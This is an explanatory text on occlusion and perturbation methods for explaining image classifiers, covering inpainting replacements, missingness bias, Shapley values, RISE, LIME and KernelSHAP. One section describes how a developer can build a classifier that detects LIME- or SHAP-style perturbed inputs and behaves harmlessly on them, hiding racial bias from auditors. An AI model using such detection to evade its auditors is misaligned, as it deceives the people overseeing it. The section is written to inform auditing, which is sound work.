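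Under conditional sampling, a patch scores highly only if the classifier uses it and the surrounding pixels don't predict it. In maps for an ostrich and a saxophone, conditional sampling concentrated the scores more on the object, while marginal sampling marked parts of the saxophone that the surrounding pixels already predict. This evidence comes from comparing a few pictures by eye. A two-pixel border can be enough to fill in a patch of sky, but it gives little information about a missing eye. The method is also slow. A 224-pixel image has 46,225 positions for a 10-pixel window, so filling each one ten times takes more than 460,000 forward passes, and Zintgraf and colleagues needed 20 to 70 minutes per image, depending on the network.

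### Painting the gap with a generator

Inpainting fills a gap using its surroundings. The simplest versions spread nearby colours inward and need no training. In *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation*, Chang, Creager and colleagues (2018) made an early case for using a trained generative model, because blur and noise produce images far from anything in the data and do not account for how the parts of a picture relate to each other.

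Agarwal and Nguyen used DeepFill, an inpainting model, to fill the hidden square in ordinary sliding-square occlusion. The main benefit was a smaller change in the output when the square covered nothing important. When a 53-pixel square was entirely outside the object's bounding box, grey filling changed the class probability by 0.09 on average and inpainting changed it by 0.04. Inpainting helped less with locating objects. It reduced the error rate from 41.9% to 39.0%, and drawing the box around the entire photograph gives about the same error rate as inpainting.

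A good generator can redraw the object that was meant to be hidden. In an example from Lindl and colleagues, the segment covering three rose hips left thin slivers of their edges visible, and LaMa, a more recent inpainting model, used the slivers to reconstruct the fruit. Widening the hidden area by 8 pixels covered the slivers, and LaMa painted background instead. However, when they tested four margins on 100 photographs, 8 pixels gave the worst average score, possibly because it also hides parts of neighbouring segments, and 3 pixels gave the best. They scored each explanation by whether it picked out a small crop that the classifier still recognised.

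Conditional replacement is better suited to hiding one patch than to hiding nearly everything, because generators do worse when most of the image is missing. When Agarwal and Nguyen used DeepFill to generate the background around birds, it produced scenery with feathers and beaks in it. *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) uses Stable Diffusion, a text-guided diffusion model, which builds an image by removing noise step by step. Its method prompts the generator with the class that the classifier ranked second and stops once half the image is gone, because beyond that point the generator often adds another object.

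In specialised fields, a generator can make the comparison clear. *Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring* (2025) lists medical studies that replace lesions with realistic healthy tissue. The score then comes from comparing a scan with a plausible scan of the same patient without the lesion, which is closer to what a clinician wants to know than a comparison with a grey square.

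However, painted content is not always realistic. Lindl and colleagues compared 50,000 masked images with 10,000 real ones using the Fréchet inception distance, which measures how far apart two sets of images are in a classifier's internal features (lower is better). LaMa scored 6.7 and flat colours 30.5, but DeepFill scored 56.5, worse than flat colours. LaMa also raised the time per LIME explanation from 4.4 to about 12 seconds and made the ranking of segments slightly less consistent from run to run.

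### When the output falls because the image looks strange

The main objection to occlusion is that it creates off-distribution inputs, such as a photograph with a grey square in it, which the classifier never trained on. When the output falls, the patch may have been important or the classifier may handle the square badly, and the score is the same either way.

Suppose that every grey patch in the three-patch image lowers the logit by an extra 1, whatever it covers. The scores become 1, 1 and 3 instead of 0, 0 and 2. The dogs now seem to matter a little, but only because of the grey fill. LRP avoids this problem because it runs the network only on the original photograph.

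Real classifiers can behave much worse than that. In a photograph of a freight car from Agarwal and Nguyen, covering part of the car with grey cut the probability of the right class from 0.832 to 0.391. Covering scattered pieces of the background with grey, with the car still in view, cut it to 0.003.

Jain and colleagues measured the problem systematically and named it missingness bias. They compared ResNet-50, a convolutional network with 26 million parameters, with ViT-S, a vision transformer with 22 million. They tested both on 10,000 ImageNet photographs, each divided into 196 squares of 16 × 16 pixels. They blacked out squares for the ResNet and removed the corresponding tokens from the transformer's input.

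When half the squares were blacked out at random, many of the ResNet's predictions fell into a few classes such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". With only a quarter of the image black, most of its new predictions were already unrelated to the photograph. Its predictions changed quickly even when the least salient squares were removed first, which suggests that the black squares did more damage than the lost content. The transformer's original prediction lasted far longer, and when it changed, the new class was usually related. Agarwal and Nguyen had found a similar concentration with grey segments. About 20.5% of 100,000 masked images were classified as "jigsaw puzzle", "maze" or "hen-of-the-wood", a mushroom.

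This makes explanations that hide many squares at once unreliable. Jain and colleagues ran LIME on the ResNet with eight replacement colours and compared the top-ranked squares for all 28 pairs of colours. The explanations agreed little more than random ones would. They then removed the top-ranked squares to see whether the prediction changed. For the ResNet, LIME's ranking and a random ranking changed predictions at roughly the same rate, so the test could not be used to distinguish the two.

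The results held for two other convolutional architectures and for several other fillings, though blur and very large squares weakened the effect. The main comparison changes both the architecture and the way of hiding patches, but an appendix separates the two. A transformer with blacked-out squares shows much less bias than the ResNet, and dropping tokens reduces the bias further. Basic occlusion hides one patch at a time, and a 16-pixel square covers only 0.5% of the image, so the bias should be smaller there. However, the 53-pixel grey square that moved the probability by 0.09 without touching the object covered only about 6% of the image.

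### Retraining, dropping tokens and correcting the output

A model that is unfamiliar with masked images can be trained on them. Jain and colleagues retrained the ResNet with half the squares blacked out in each picture. Its predictions became much steadier, and the removal test could again distinguish LIME's explanations from random ones. Training took about 20 hours on four GPUs. The more serious drawback is that the explanation now describes a different model. If the original classifier relied on leads and masked training taught the new one to use the dogs instead, the new map would not show the flaw the user was looking for. A developer can avoid this problem by training with masks from the start and deploying that model.

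Dropping tokens requires no change to the trained weights, because the later layers of a vision transformer accept any number of tokens. Each token carries its position, so the remaining tokens keep their places. When a patch does not line up with the squares that the tokens represent, Jain and colleagues drop every token the patch touches, which removes slightly more than intended. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) gives examples in which transformers still classify an image correctly after losing tokens, while a ResNet-50 misclassifies the masked version.

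Jain and colleagues retrained the transformer with dropped tokens, and its behaviour hardly changed. This suggests that a transformer trained on 196 tokens can already handle 150 of them without the disruption that grey squares cause in a ResNet. However, dropping tokens requires access to the forward pass so that the user can edit it, which gives up occlusion's main advantage over LRP. The method also doesn't work for convolutional networks. Even a model's built-in support for missing inputs can add bias. XGBoost, a widely used decision-tree model, accepts blank values, but Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, found that using them made the bias worse on two medical datasets.

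Sridhar and colleagues propose a correction that takes much less computation. They leave the model unchanged and pass its logits z through one extra linear layer, Wz + b. They fit W and b so that the corrected prediction on a masked input matches the model's prediction on the complete input, ideally with a separate W and b for each fraction of features hidden. In the example with the grey penalty, adding 1 to the logit whenever one patch is grey would restore the scores 0, 0 and 2. On medical images, text and tables, the extra layer often reduced the bias more than retraining did.

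The number of parameters in the correction grows with the square of the number of classes, from 6 for two classes to about a million for ImageNet's 1,000, and Sridhar and colleagues warn of overfitting. Their measure of bias compares how often the model predicts each class on masked and on complete inputs, so it counts some correct changes as bias. For example, a brain scan with its tumour covered ought to look healthier. As with retraining, the heatmap describes the corrected model, which may not be the one in use.

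### Models that detect the masking

A developer can exploit the strangeness of masked inputs to hide a model's bias. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) built classifiers that discriminate on real cases but look harmless when LIME or SHAP is used to explain them. Both methods change many combinations of features and record the outputs. The deceptive classifier uses a detector to decide whether an input is real or altered, then sends real inputs to a biased model and altered ones to a harmless model.

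The detector was easy to train. Slack and colleagues altered copies of each record in their data the way LIME or SHAP would, then trained an ordinary random forest to tell the copies from the originals. In one experiment, which used records of 6,172 defendants from Florida, the biased model predicted reoffending from race alone, while the harmless model used one or two invented features uncorrelated with race. They did the same with data on crime in communities and on German loan applicants. They report that neither LIME nor SHAP flagged race or gender as important for any test case.

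These were tables rather than photographs, but a flat square should be even easier to detect. Suppose a classifier uses only the lead to score ordinary photographs, with output 8c. Its developer adds a detector for grey squares and makes the model output 8a whenever the detector finds one. The full photograph gives 8. Hiding a gives 0, and hiding b or c still gives 8, so the occlusion scores for a, b and c are 8, 0 and 0. The heatmap attributes the whole score to the dog and none to the lead, even though the lead alone determines the output for every real photograph.

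An auditor who has only query access should therefore be wary of using a standard grey square, because the developer can anticipate it. Realistic inpainting makes hidden patches harder to detect, as does keeping the choice of replacement secret. *SHLIME* (2025) attempts to defend LIME and SHAP. These precautions matter less to developers examining their own models, because their main concern is accidental bias.

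### How the replacement changes a comparison of methods

Blücher and colleagues compared five replacements: the average colour of the dataset, the same region of a random training image, a flat colour taken from the photograph itself, a simple inpainting routine and a diffusion model. They cut images into squares, SLIC superpixels or the objects outlined by Segment Anything. They tested a ResNet-50 with standard training, a ResNet-50 trained with a newer recipe that heavily alters the training images, and the vision transformer that Jain and colleagues had used.

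The reference-out-of-model-scope score, or R-OMS, measures how well a replacement works. It is the average probability of the originally predicted class as patches are hidden in random order, from nothing hidden to everything hidden. Despite the name, a high score is good, because it means that the model can still use what remains visible. The score tracks the original class instead of the most probable one because a model can be confident without handling the picture well. For example, pasting part of a duck into a photograph of a dog can make the model very confident about "duck".

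The choice of replacement affected the score most, with a typical variation of 0.188, compared with 0.074 for the number of patches, 0.055 for the model and 0.037 for the patch shape. Diffusion scored highest. Pixels from a random training image did badly even though they are real photographic content, apparently because they don't match the rest of the picture. On the transformer, diffusion gave results close to those of dropping tokens, even in the activations of the inner layers, which is fairly strong evidence for both techniques because they are so different.

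When flat colours replaced the hidden patches, the standard ResNet's confidence fell quickly, while the ResNet trained with the newer recipe kept predicting the right class with much of the image covered. Jain and colleagues had trained their networks with only random crops and flips. The bias they found is therefore partly a product of the training recipe, and convolutional networks may not all have it to the same degree.

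The best patch size also depends on the replacement. Flat colours and training-image pixels worked better with a few large patches, while inpainting and diffusion worked better with many small ones, since a small gap is easier to fill convincingly. Object-shaped segments raised the scores of the simple replacements but lowered those of inpainting and diffusion. Blücher and colleagues link the increase to information leaking through the segment's outline. They advise that using Segment Anything to produce these segments is generally not worth the computation.

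The 40 set-ups of their deletion tests combine the five replacements with four patch counts (25, 100, 500 and 5,000) and the two ResNets, on 100 ImageNet photographs. Among the methods they ranked were LRP, saliency (the absolute size of the gradient) and integrated gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the photograph. Their opening example compares these three methods in four set-ups. Two different orders occur, and changing either the replacement or the order of hiding switches from one to the other:

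| Rank | Training-image pixels, most important first | Training-image pixels, least important first | Diffusion, most important first | Diffusion, least important first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Integrated gradients | LRP | LRP | Integrated gradients |
| 2 | LRP | Saliency | Saliency | LRP |
| 3 | Saliency | Integrated gradients | Integrated gradients | Saliency |

Integrated gradients moves from first to last in the ranking when only the replacement changes, while LRP ranks first or second throughout. Blücher and colleagues point out that someone promoting a method could choose the set-up in which it ranks highest.

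Sorting the 40 set-ups by R-OMS revealed some pattern in when the tests agreed. Tests that start by hiding the most important patches agreed with each other when the score was high, while tests that start with the least important agreed best at middling scores. At low scores, a random ranking beat established methods, because the output collapses almost regardless of which patches are hidden. SRG, which combines both orders, was designed to reduce this dependence on the set-up.

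R-OMS needs only the model's outputs, so anyone who can run occlusion can compute it. But it shouldn't be the only criterion, because a generator that paints every hidden object back would score almost perfectly while hiding nothing, and a weak blur would do well for the same reason. The bird experiment provides the other test needed, which is whether an object's class disappears when the whole object is covered. In the three-patch photograph, a suitable replacement should bring the logit close to 0 when it covers both dogs and the lead, and leave it near 8 when it covers a piece of empty pavement.

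When no replacement passes both checks, it helps to draw the map twice, once with a flat colour and once with inpainting. A flat colour tends to inflate scores because it makes the picture strange, while inpainting can restore what it should hide, which tends to lower them. A patch that ranks high on both maps is unlikely to do so because of either fault.

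## Hiding one patch at a time or many at once

Basic occlusion hides one patch at a time. With 49 patches, it uses only 49 of about 560 trillion possible masks. A user can instead show one patch and hide all the others, or hide random combinations and average the results. The choice matters when patches interact, meaning the effect of hiding one depends on which others are visible.

### Duplicated evidence and combined evidence

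Hiding one patch at a time gives the three patches of the photograph scores of 0, 0 and 2, because either dog is enough on its own. In *Explaining by Removing*, Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) describe a framework that covers 26 explanation methods. They warn that removing features one at a time can give near-zero scores to a whole group of correlated features that matter together.

Hiding one patch at a time leads to the opposite error when evidence works only in combination. If the first 6 points of the output depend on both dogs being visible, so that f = 6ab + 2c, the scores are 6, 6 and 2. They add up to 14, although the output is 8, because the 6 points are counted once for each dog.

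Showing one patch at a time makes the opposite error on each model. Each patch's score is the output with only that patch visible, minus the output with everything hidden. For the original model, the scores are 6, 6 and 2, which count the duplicated evidence twice. For the model that needs both dogs, they are 0, 0 and 2, which miss the dogs' contribution.

These errors also affect the ranking of the patches. On the original model, hiding one patch ranks the lead first and gets an SRG of −0.5, while showing one patch ranks the dogs first and gets +0.5. The two results swap on the model that needs both dogs, so neither design is reliable unless the user already knows how the patches interact.

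Scoring each patch both when it alone is hidden and when it alone is shown helps to find out how it interacts with other patches. If a patch scores higher when shown alone than when hidden alone, other patches probably duplicate it. If it scores lower, it probably depends on other patches being visible. The lead scores 2 both ways because it acts independently. However, showing one patch out of 49 leaves 98% of the image hidden, which makes the problems with replacements much worse.

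### Shapley values

Another option is to measure each patch's effect in many contexts and average the results. Starting with everything hidden, we reveal the patches one at a time and credit each with the resulting rise in output. In the order a, b, c, patch a gets 6, b gets 0 and c gets 2. In the order b, a, c, patch a gets 0, b gets 6 and c still gets 2. The Shapley value of a patch is its average credit over all possible orders. Patch a comes before b in half of the orders, so the Shapley values are 3 for a, 3 for b and 2 for c.

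With n patches, the formula for patch p is

φₚ = Σ_S [ |S|! · (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ f(S and p visible) − f(only S visible) ]

The sum runs over every set S of the other patches, and |S| is the number of patches in the set. The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly those patches come before p. For patch a, the possible sets are none, {b}, {c} and {b, c}. Their shares are 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3, and revealing patch a raises the output by 6, 0, 6 and 0, which gives a weighted average of 3. Blücher and colleagues point out that showing only one patch measures just the term where S is empty, and hiding only one patch measures just the term where S contains all the other patches.

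Lloyd Shapley devised the formula in 1953 to divide the proceeds of a cooperative game among its players. Shapley values add up to the output with everything visible minus the output with everything hidden. Patches that have the same effect in every context get the same score, and a patch that never has any effect gets zero. If a model is the sum of two others, its scores are the sums of theirs. No other scoring rule has all these properties, but the rule is unique only after the user has chosen how to define f when patches are missing. Sarpong and Commey say this choice is often the most consequential one in this family of methods.

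Forty-nine patches have about 6 × 10⁶² orders, so in practice people use a random sample. Mitchell, Cooper and colleagues (2021), in *Sampling Permutations for Shapley Value Estimation*, describe the standard procedure:

1. Draw a random order and run the model with everything hidden.
2. Reveal the patches in that order, running the model after each one, and record each change in output.
3. Repeat with new orders, and average the changes for each patch.

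Each order takes n + 1 forward passes and gives one measurement for every patch, because the output after revealing one patch is also the output before revealing the next. The estimate is correct on average for any model, however few orders the user draws.

Following each order with its reverse makes the estimate more accurate. The order a, b, c gives patches a, b and c the values 6, 0 and 2, and the order c, b, a gives them 0, 6 and 2. The averages, 3, 3 and 2, are exact. *Shapley Values* (2025) shows that one order and its reverse are enough for any model in which patches interact only in pairs. Each patch in a pair comes second in one of the two orders, so each gets half of the interaction.

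The model that needs both dogs also has Shapley values of 3, 3 and 2, as does a model in which each dog adds 3. The values divide the output sensibly in all three cases, but they don't show whether the dogs duplicate each other, depend on each other or act independently. Comparing the score from hiding one patch with the score from showing only one patch does distinguish these cases.

### RISE

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, score each pixel by the average output over random masks in which it is visible. Their procedure for a 224-pixel image is:

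1. Draw a 7 × 7 grid in which each cell is visible with probability 0.5.
2. Enlarge the grid to 256 × 256 pixels by bilinear interpolation, which blends neighbouring values, so that the mask fades gradually between 0 and 1.
3. Cut out a 224 × 224 area at a random position, multiply the image by this mask and record the probability of the chosen class.
4. Repeat for N masks, then add up the masks, each weighted by the output it produced.

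In symbols, the score of pixel u is

S(u) = 1/(N·p) · Σᵢ f(x ⊙ Mᵢ) · Mᵢ(u)

where p is the probability that a cell is visible, Mᵢ(u) is the value of mask i at pixel u, and ⊙ means multiplying pixel by pixel. Petsiuk and colleagues used 4,000 masks for VGG16, an older convolutional network, and 8,000 for ResNet-50.

With whole patches and all eight masks, the three-patch example gives RISE scores of 7, 7 and 6.5. Patch a, for instance, is visible in four masks, whose outputs of 6, 6, 8 and 8 average 7. Each score is an average output, not a contribution, so a patch of empty pavement that has no effect would still score 5.5, the average over all eight masks. Only the differences between RISE scores are therefore informative.

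The scores are easier to read if the user subtracts from each one the average output when that patch is hidden. These averages are 4, 4 and 4.5, so the differences are 3, 3 and 2, and the pavement gets 0. Game theorists call this difference the Banzhaf value. If the user runs every mask, it ranks the patches in the same order as RISE, because each difference is twice the amount by which the RISE score exceeds 5.5.

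RISE's formula is also less reliable with few masks because it divides by the expected number of masks in which a pixel is visible, not the actual number. If the pavement happens to be visible in 30 out of 50 masks, it scores about 6.6 and ranks above the lead. Dividing by the actual count removes this error.

Petsiuk and colleagues used smooth masks to avoid hiding pixels independently, because tiny scattered changes can have large and misleading effects on a network, and because there would be far too many possible masks to sample. Gradual edges also avoid adding sharp outlines to the photograph. The random shift moves the cell borders from mask to mask, so the map depends less on where the grid falls. Smoothing makes neighbouring pixels change together, so a mask is more likely to remove a whole local pattern. However, *On Gradient-like Explanation under a Black-box Setting* (2023), which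 uses random masks to estimate gradients, notes that this also makes the pixels' effects harder to separate.

Petsiuk and colleagues compared RISE with LIME and a sliding square on ImageNet photographs, using ResNet-50. In the deletion test, where lower is better, RISE scored 0.108, LIME 0.122 and the sliding square 0.142. They also ran an insertion test, which starts from a blurred image and restores the most important pixels first. In this test, where higher is better, RISE scored 0.727, LIME 0.694 and the sliding square 0.662.

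The number of forward passes differed widely, though. RISE used 8,000 masks, LIME used 1,000, and a 64-pixel square with a stride of 8 has 441 positions. The experiment therefore can't separate the benefit of hiding patches in combination from that of running the model more often. Petsiuk and colleagues also show some noisy maps, especially for images with objects of varying sizes.

### LIME

LIME approximates the model near one input with a simpler model that people can read. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, divide an image into superpixels, grey out random sets of them and record the outputs. They then fit a linear model to the results,

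g(z) = w₀ + Σₚ wₚzₚ

where zₚ is 1 if patch p is visible and 0 if it is hidden. The fit minimises Σ π(z)·(f(z) − g(z))², and the weight π(z) = exp(−D²/σ²) shrinks as the masked image gets further from the original. D is the distance between the two, and σ controls how quickly the weight falls. The coefficient wₚ is the score of patch p.

If all eight masks in the three-patch example have equal weight, the best fit is 1.5 + 3a + 3b + 2c. The scores are again 3, 3 and 2, because an unweighted linear fit to all masks gives the Banzhaf values, as Covert and colleagues show. The fit is off by 1.5 on every mask. For the full photograph, for example, it predicts 9.5 instead of 8. It explains 71% of the variation in the outputs. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest reporting how well the linear model fits, because there may be no accurate linear explanation if the original model is highly nonlinear even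 close to the input.

The weights in the fit can change the scores a lot. If each additional hidden patch halves a mask's weight, the scores become 2, 2 and 2, and the dogs no longer rank above the lead. If almost all the weight is on masks that hide at most one patch, the scores approach 0, 0 and 2, as in basic occlusion. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) reports that the choice of weights significantly changes how a fit assigns credit for nonlinear effects. LIME maps are therefore comparable only if they use the same weights.

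To keep explanations short, LIME also gives nonzero scores to at most K patches. It selects these patches with Lasso, a kind of regression that pushes small coefficients to zero, and then refits the linear model using only those patches. With equal weights and K = 2, it would keep the dogs and drop the lead. A zero score can therefore mean that a patch has no effect or that LIME didn't select it.

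Methods that hide patches cannot explain some behaviour. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", where no particular patch is responsible for the label. On text, however, LIME exposed a serious fault in a classifier that separated messages about Christianity from messages about atheism. The classifier was 94% accurate on held-out messages, but it relied partly on words such as "Posting" and "Host". In the training data, 99% of the messages that contained "Posting" were in the atheism class.

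### KernelSHAP

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, kept LIME's linear fit but replaced its weights, which they regarded as heuristic, with weights that produce Shapley values. In their method, KernelSHAP, a mask with k of n patches visible has the weight

π(k) = (n − 1) / [ C(n, k) · k · (n − k) ]

where C(n, k) is the number of masks with k visible patches. The weight is infinite when everything is visible or everything is hidden, so the fit has to match those two outputs exactly. With three patches, the other six masks all have a weight of 1/3. A fit that equals 0 for the hidden image and 8 for the full one then gives 3, 3 and 2, without LIME's error of 1.5 on the full photograph.

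With 49 patches, the 98 masks that hide or show exactly one patch carry about 23% of the finite weight, so KernelSHAP depends heavily on images that are almost complete or almost entirely hidden. A poor replacement for the hidden patches can badly distort the images that are almost entirely hidden.

KernelSHAP scores are Shapley values estimated from a sample of masks. The usual implementation fills in hidden features by marginal replacement, which assumes that features are independent. In *Improving KernelSHAP*, Covert and Lee (2020) could not prove that the standard version is correct on average. In 250 runs on a prediction from census data, however, its bias was negligible, and its scores varied much less between runs than those of an unbiased version.

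Shapley and Banzhaf values agree in the running example because its only interaction is between two patches. They can differ when more patches interact. Suppose there are three dogs, each in its own patch, and any one of them gives the full 6 points. The Shapley values are 2 each, which add up to 6, while the Banzhaf values are 1.5 each, which add up to 4.5. If the user merges two of these patches, the merged patch has a Banzhaf value of 3, the sum of its parts. Its Shapley value is also 3, although the two separate patches had a total of 4. Shapley values suit a user who wants the scores to add up to the whole output, while Banzhaf values are less sensitive to how the user divides the image.

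The table compares the designs on the original three-patch model and on the one that needs both dogs. Each cell lists the scores of a, b and c.

| Design | Either dog is enough | Both dogs are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Hide one patch | 0, 0, 2 | 6, 6, 2 |
| Show one patch | 6, 6, 2 | 0, 0, 2 |
| Shapley value (order sampling, KernelSHAP) | 3, 3, 2 | 3, 3, 2 |
| Average when visible (RISE) | 7, 7, 6.5 | 4, 4, 3.5 |
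| Average when visible minus average when hidden | 3, 3, 2 | 3, 3, 2 |
| Unweighted linear fit (core of LIME) | 3, 3, 2 | 3, 3, 2 |

In both models, all the designs that average over many masks rank the dogs above the lead, and this ranking has an SRG of +0.5.

### Searching for a single mask

Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, search for one good mask instead of averaging over many. They look for either the smallest region whose removal sharply lowers the output (the "deletion game") or the smallest region that keeps the output high on its own (the "preservation game"). They adjust the mask over 300 steps of gradient descent, so the search accounts for joint effects but needs gradients from the model.

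The search can also exploit weaknesses in the network. For one photograph, it added sharp marks to the sky instead of removing the pole the classifier had recognised. Fong and Vedaldi reduced this problem by using smooth, low-resolution masks and shifting the image slightly at each step. Their method must also balance the size of the region against the change in output. *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks* (2019) avoids this trade-off by fixing the size in advance.

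When evidence is duplicated, such a search has no unique answer. In the three-patch example, the smallest region that keeps the output at 6 is either dog, and which one the search finds is a matter of chance. Byra and Skibbe (2025), in *Generating visual explanations from deep networks using implicit neural representations*, repeat the search with a penalty for overlapping the regions already found. They report that a classifier can associate a label both with the object and with areas that usually accompany it. A single mask could therefore miss either the object or those areas.

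### Which choices matter in practice

Each of these methods usually combines several choices, so a comparison between RISE and LIME also compares their patches, masks and numbers of forward passes. *Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality* (Pihlgren and Främling, 2024) separates these choices and tests more than 300 combinations. The study explained the top predictions of three convolutional networks (AlexNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-50) on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, one from each class, using nearly a billion forward passes.

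One study divided each image into a 7 × 7 grid or about 49 SLIC superpixels, and faded hidden segments towards the average colour of ImageNet. It hid one segment at a time, showed one at a time, or hid each segment at random with probability 0.5. A fourth design, similar to KernelSHAP's default, started with masks that hid or showed as few segments as possible. The study then calculated scores from the same outputs in several ways, including RISE's average, LIME's unweighted fit and KernelSHAP's weighted fit.

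They measured quality with SRG, as a percentage, and hid pixels in ten steps by replacing them with the photograph's average colour. The table gives averages over the three networks and the ways of segmenting, smoothing and assigning scores to pixels.

| Masks | Number of masks | RISE | LIME | KernelSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hide one segment | At most 50 | 13.3% | 13.3% | 13.3% |
| Show one segment | At most 50 | 14.9% | 14.9% | 14.9% |
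| Random | 50 | 16.0% | 6.8% | 6.8% |
| Random | 400 | 22.9% | 24.1% | 22.3% |
| Random | 4,000 or 8,000 | 25.6% | 25.8% | 24.0% |

With one segment hidden or shown at a time, all the formulas rank the segments identically. With 400 or more random masks, they differ by less than two percentage points. The choice of masks matters much more than the formula. With about 50 forward passes each, RISE's average over random masks scores 2.7 points higher than hiding one segment at a time, so the advantage of hiding segments in combination doesn't come only from running the model more often. Using thousands of masks adds almost 10 more points.

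Showing one segment did slightly better than hiding one, which is what duplicated evidence would produce. But if the output was a probability close to 1, hiding one segment would have hardly changed it even without duplication, so we can't tell from the averages which explanation is right.

LIME collapses at 50 random masks because its linear model must fit 50 unknowns (49 segment weights and a constant) to 50 outputs. The fit can match every output exactly, but it then attributes the effects of interactions between segments to individual segments.

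The three-patch model shows how badly this can go. A linear fit to it has three weights and a constant, so four masks can be enough for an exact fit. Suppose the random masks are 100, 010, 110 and 001, whose outputs are 6, 6, 6 and 2. The only linear model that matches all four is 6 − 4c, which gives the patches scores of 0, 0 and −4. The lead therefore appears to be strong evidence against "pomeranian", although it always adds 2. RISE's average over the same masks gives 6, 6 and 2, which ranks the patches correctly. An average stays within the range of the recorded outputs, so it can't produce a score as extreme as −4.

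A linear fit generally has to invert a matrix built from the masks, as Covert and Lee's derivation for KernelSHAP shows. When there are barely as many random masks as unknowns, small differences between outputs can cause large differences between scores. Masks that hide one segment at a time avoid this because each isolates a single segment. LIME scores 13.3% with them. With 400 random masks, there are eight outputs for every unknown, and LIME does slightly better than RISE.

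The masks modelled on KernelSHAP's default did worse than random ones at 400 masks and above, even with KernelSHAP's own formula. With 4,000 or 8,000 masks, they scored 18.8% using that formula, compared with 24.0% for random masks. This design starts with masks that hide or show only a few of the 49 segments, and there are so many ways to choose up to three that it uses up all 8,000 masks before it reaches four. It therefore never tests an image that is about half hidden, and it can miss evidence that appears in four or more segments.

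SRG may exaggerate this difference. It hides pixels cumulatively with a flat colour, so many of its test images are about half hidden, like the images used in random masking. This gives random masking an advantage. The results are strong evidence that random masking predicts what happens as large parts of an image disappear, but weaker evidence that it predicts the effect of small changes to an otherwise complete photograph.

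Segmentation and smoothing had smaller but consistent effects. Pihlgren and Främling used smooth masks throughout, and tested whether to give every pixel in a segment the same score or to calculate a separate score for each pixel. The separate score is

score of pixel u = Σₛ wₛ·mₛ(u) / Σₛ mₛ(u)

where wₛ is the score of segment s and mₛ(u) is how strongly hiding that segment dims the pixel. If hiding patch a dims a pixel by 0.8 and hiding patch c dims it by 0.2, the pixel's score is 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 2, or 2.8. This extends RISE's pixel scores to LIME and KernelSHAP.

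| Segments and smoothing | Scores per | RISE | LIME | KernelSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, bilinear | Segment | 15.9% | 14.9% | 14.5% |
| Grid, bilinear | Pixel | 17.6% | 16.5% | 16.4% |
| Grid, Gaussian | Segment | 15.8% | 15.0% | 14.6% |
| Grid, Gaussian | Pixel | 17.8% | 16.8% | 16.7% |
| SLIC, Gaussian | Segment | 18.0% | 17.4% | 17.5% |
| SLIC, Gaussian | Pixel | 18.8% | 18.2% | 18.3% |

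These figures are lower than the best results above because they average over all the mask designs, including the weak ones. Scoring per pixel added about 2 points on a grid and 0.8 on SLIC superpixels. Replacing the grid with superpixels added 2 to 3 points when scoring per segment and 1 to 2 when scoring per pixel. Gaussian blurring of the mask edges did no better than bilinear enlargement on the grid but, unlike bilinear enlargement, it works on irregular segments.

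Part of the gain from pixel scores may come from how SRG handles ties. When every pixel in a segment has the same score, the test hides them in an arbitrary order, whereas separate scores give it a smooth order. Pihlgren and Främling also left out RISE's random shift because the other formulas can't use it, so the study didn't measure how much the shift contributes. The choice and number of masks had the largest effect. Segmentation and smoothing, which the paper's title emphasises, mattered more than the formula once there were enough masks.

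## How many forward passes are needed, and how to need fewer

The cost of occlusion depends mainly on the number of forward passes, which the user can work out before running the model. For a square image H pixels wide, a window k pixels wide and a stride of s, the count is

(⌊(H − k)/s⌋ + 1)² + 1

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. The expression in the outer brackets is the number of window positions along one side, and the final 1 is the pass on the original image. For a 224-pixel image and a 16-pixel window that moves 16 pixels at a time, there are 14 positions along each side, or 196 in all, which makes 197 passes. Averaging over K sampled replacements multiplies the number of positions by K. For a text of n tokens, Bastings and Filippova give the count as n + 1.

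| Design | Count | Forward passes |
|---|---|---|
| 16-pixel window, stride 16 | 14² + 1 | 197 |
| 16-pixel window, stride 8 | 27² + 1 | 730 |
| One pixel at a time | 224² + 1 | 50,177 |
| 16-pixel window, stride 8, ten replacements | 10 × 27² + 1 | 7,291 |
| Text of 500 tokens, one token at a time | 500 + 1 | 501 |
| Exact Shapley values, 12 patches | 2¹² | 4,096 |
| Exact Shapley values, 49 patches | 2⁴⁹ | About 560 trillion |

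If the stride does not divide H − k evenly, the windows miss a strip along two edges. For example, 50-pixel windows placed side by side leave the last 24 pixels visible in every pass.

In the three-patch example, basic occlusion takes four passes and exact Shapley values take eight. Each extra patch adds one pass to basic occlusion but doubles the number needed for exact Shapley values. Exact values are still practical for a dozen patches, which require about as many passes as the 4,000 random masks that RISE used for VGG16. They are impractical for the 196 patches of a vision transformer, where even estimates take many passes. *Learning to Estimate Shapley Values with Vision Transformers* (Covert, Kim and Lee, 2022) found that KernelSHAP needed more than 100,000 masks to converge.

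### How sampling error falls

Basic occlusion with a fixed replacement gives the same map every time, but RISE and Shapley sampling draw masks at random, so their scores vary from run to run. A patch's RISE score is essentially the average output over the masks that leave the patch visible. If there are m such masks and their outputs have a standard deviation of σ, the typical error of that average is σ/√m.

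Suppose σ is 0.2 and each patch is visible half the time. With 400 masks, each patch is visible in about 200, and the error is 0.2/√200, or about 0.014. With 8,000 masks, the error is 0.2/√4,000, or about 0.003. Twenty times as many passes therefore reduce the error by a factor of only about 4.5.

Whether an error of 0.014 is small enough depends on how close the patches' averages are. The difference between two patches' averages also has an error of about 0.014, because the two averages share half of their masks and the outputs for those masks cancel. If the true averages differ by 0.01, a run with 400 masks ranks the two patches in the wrong order about one time in four. With 8,000 masks, this happens less than one time in 1,000.

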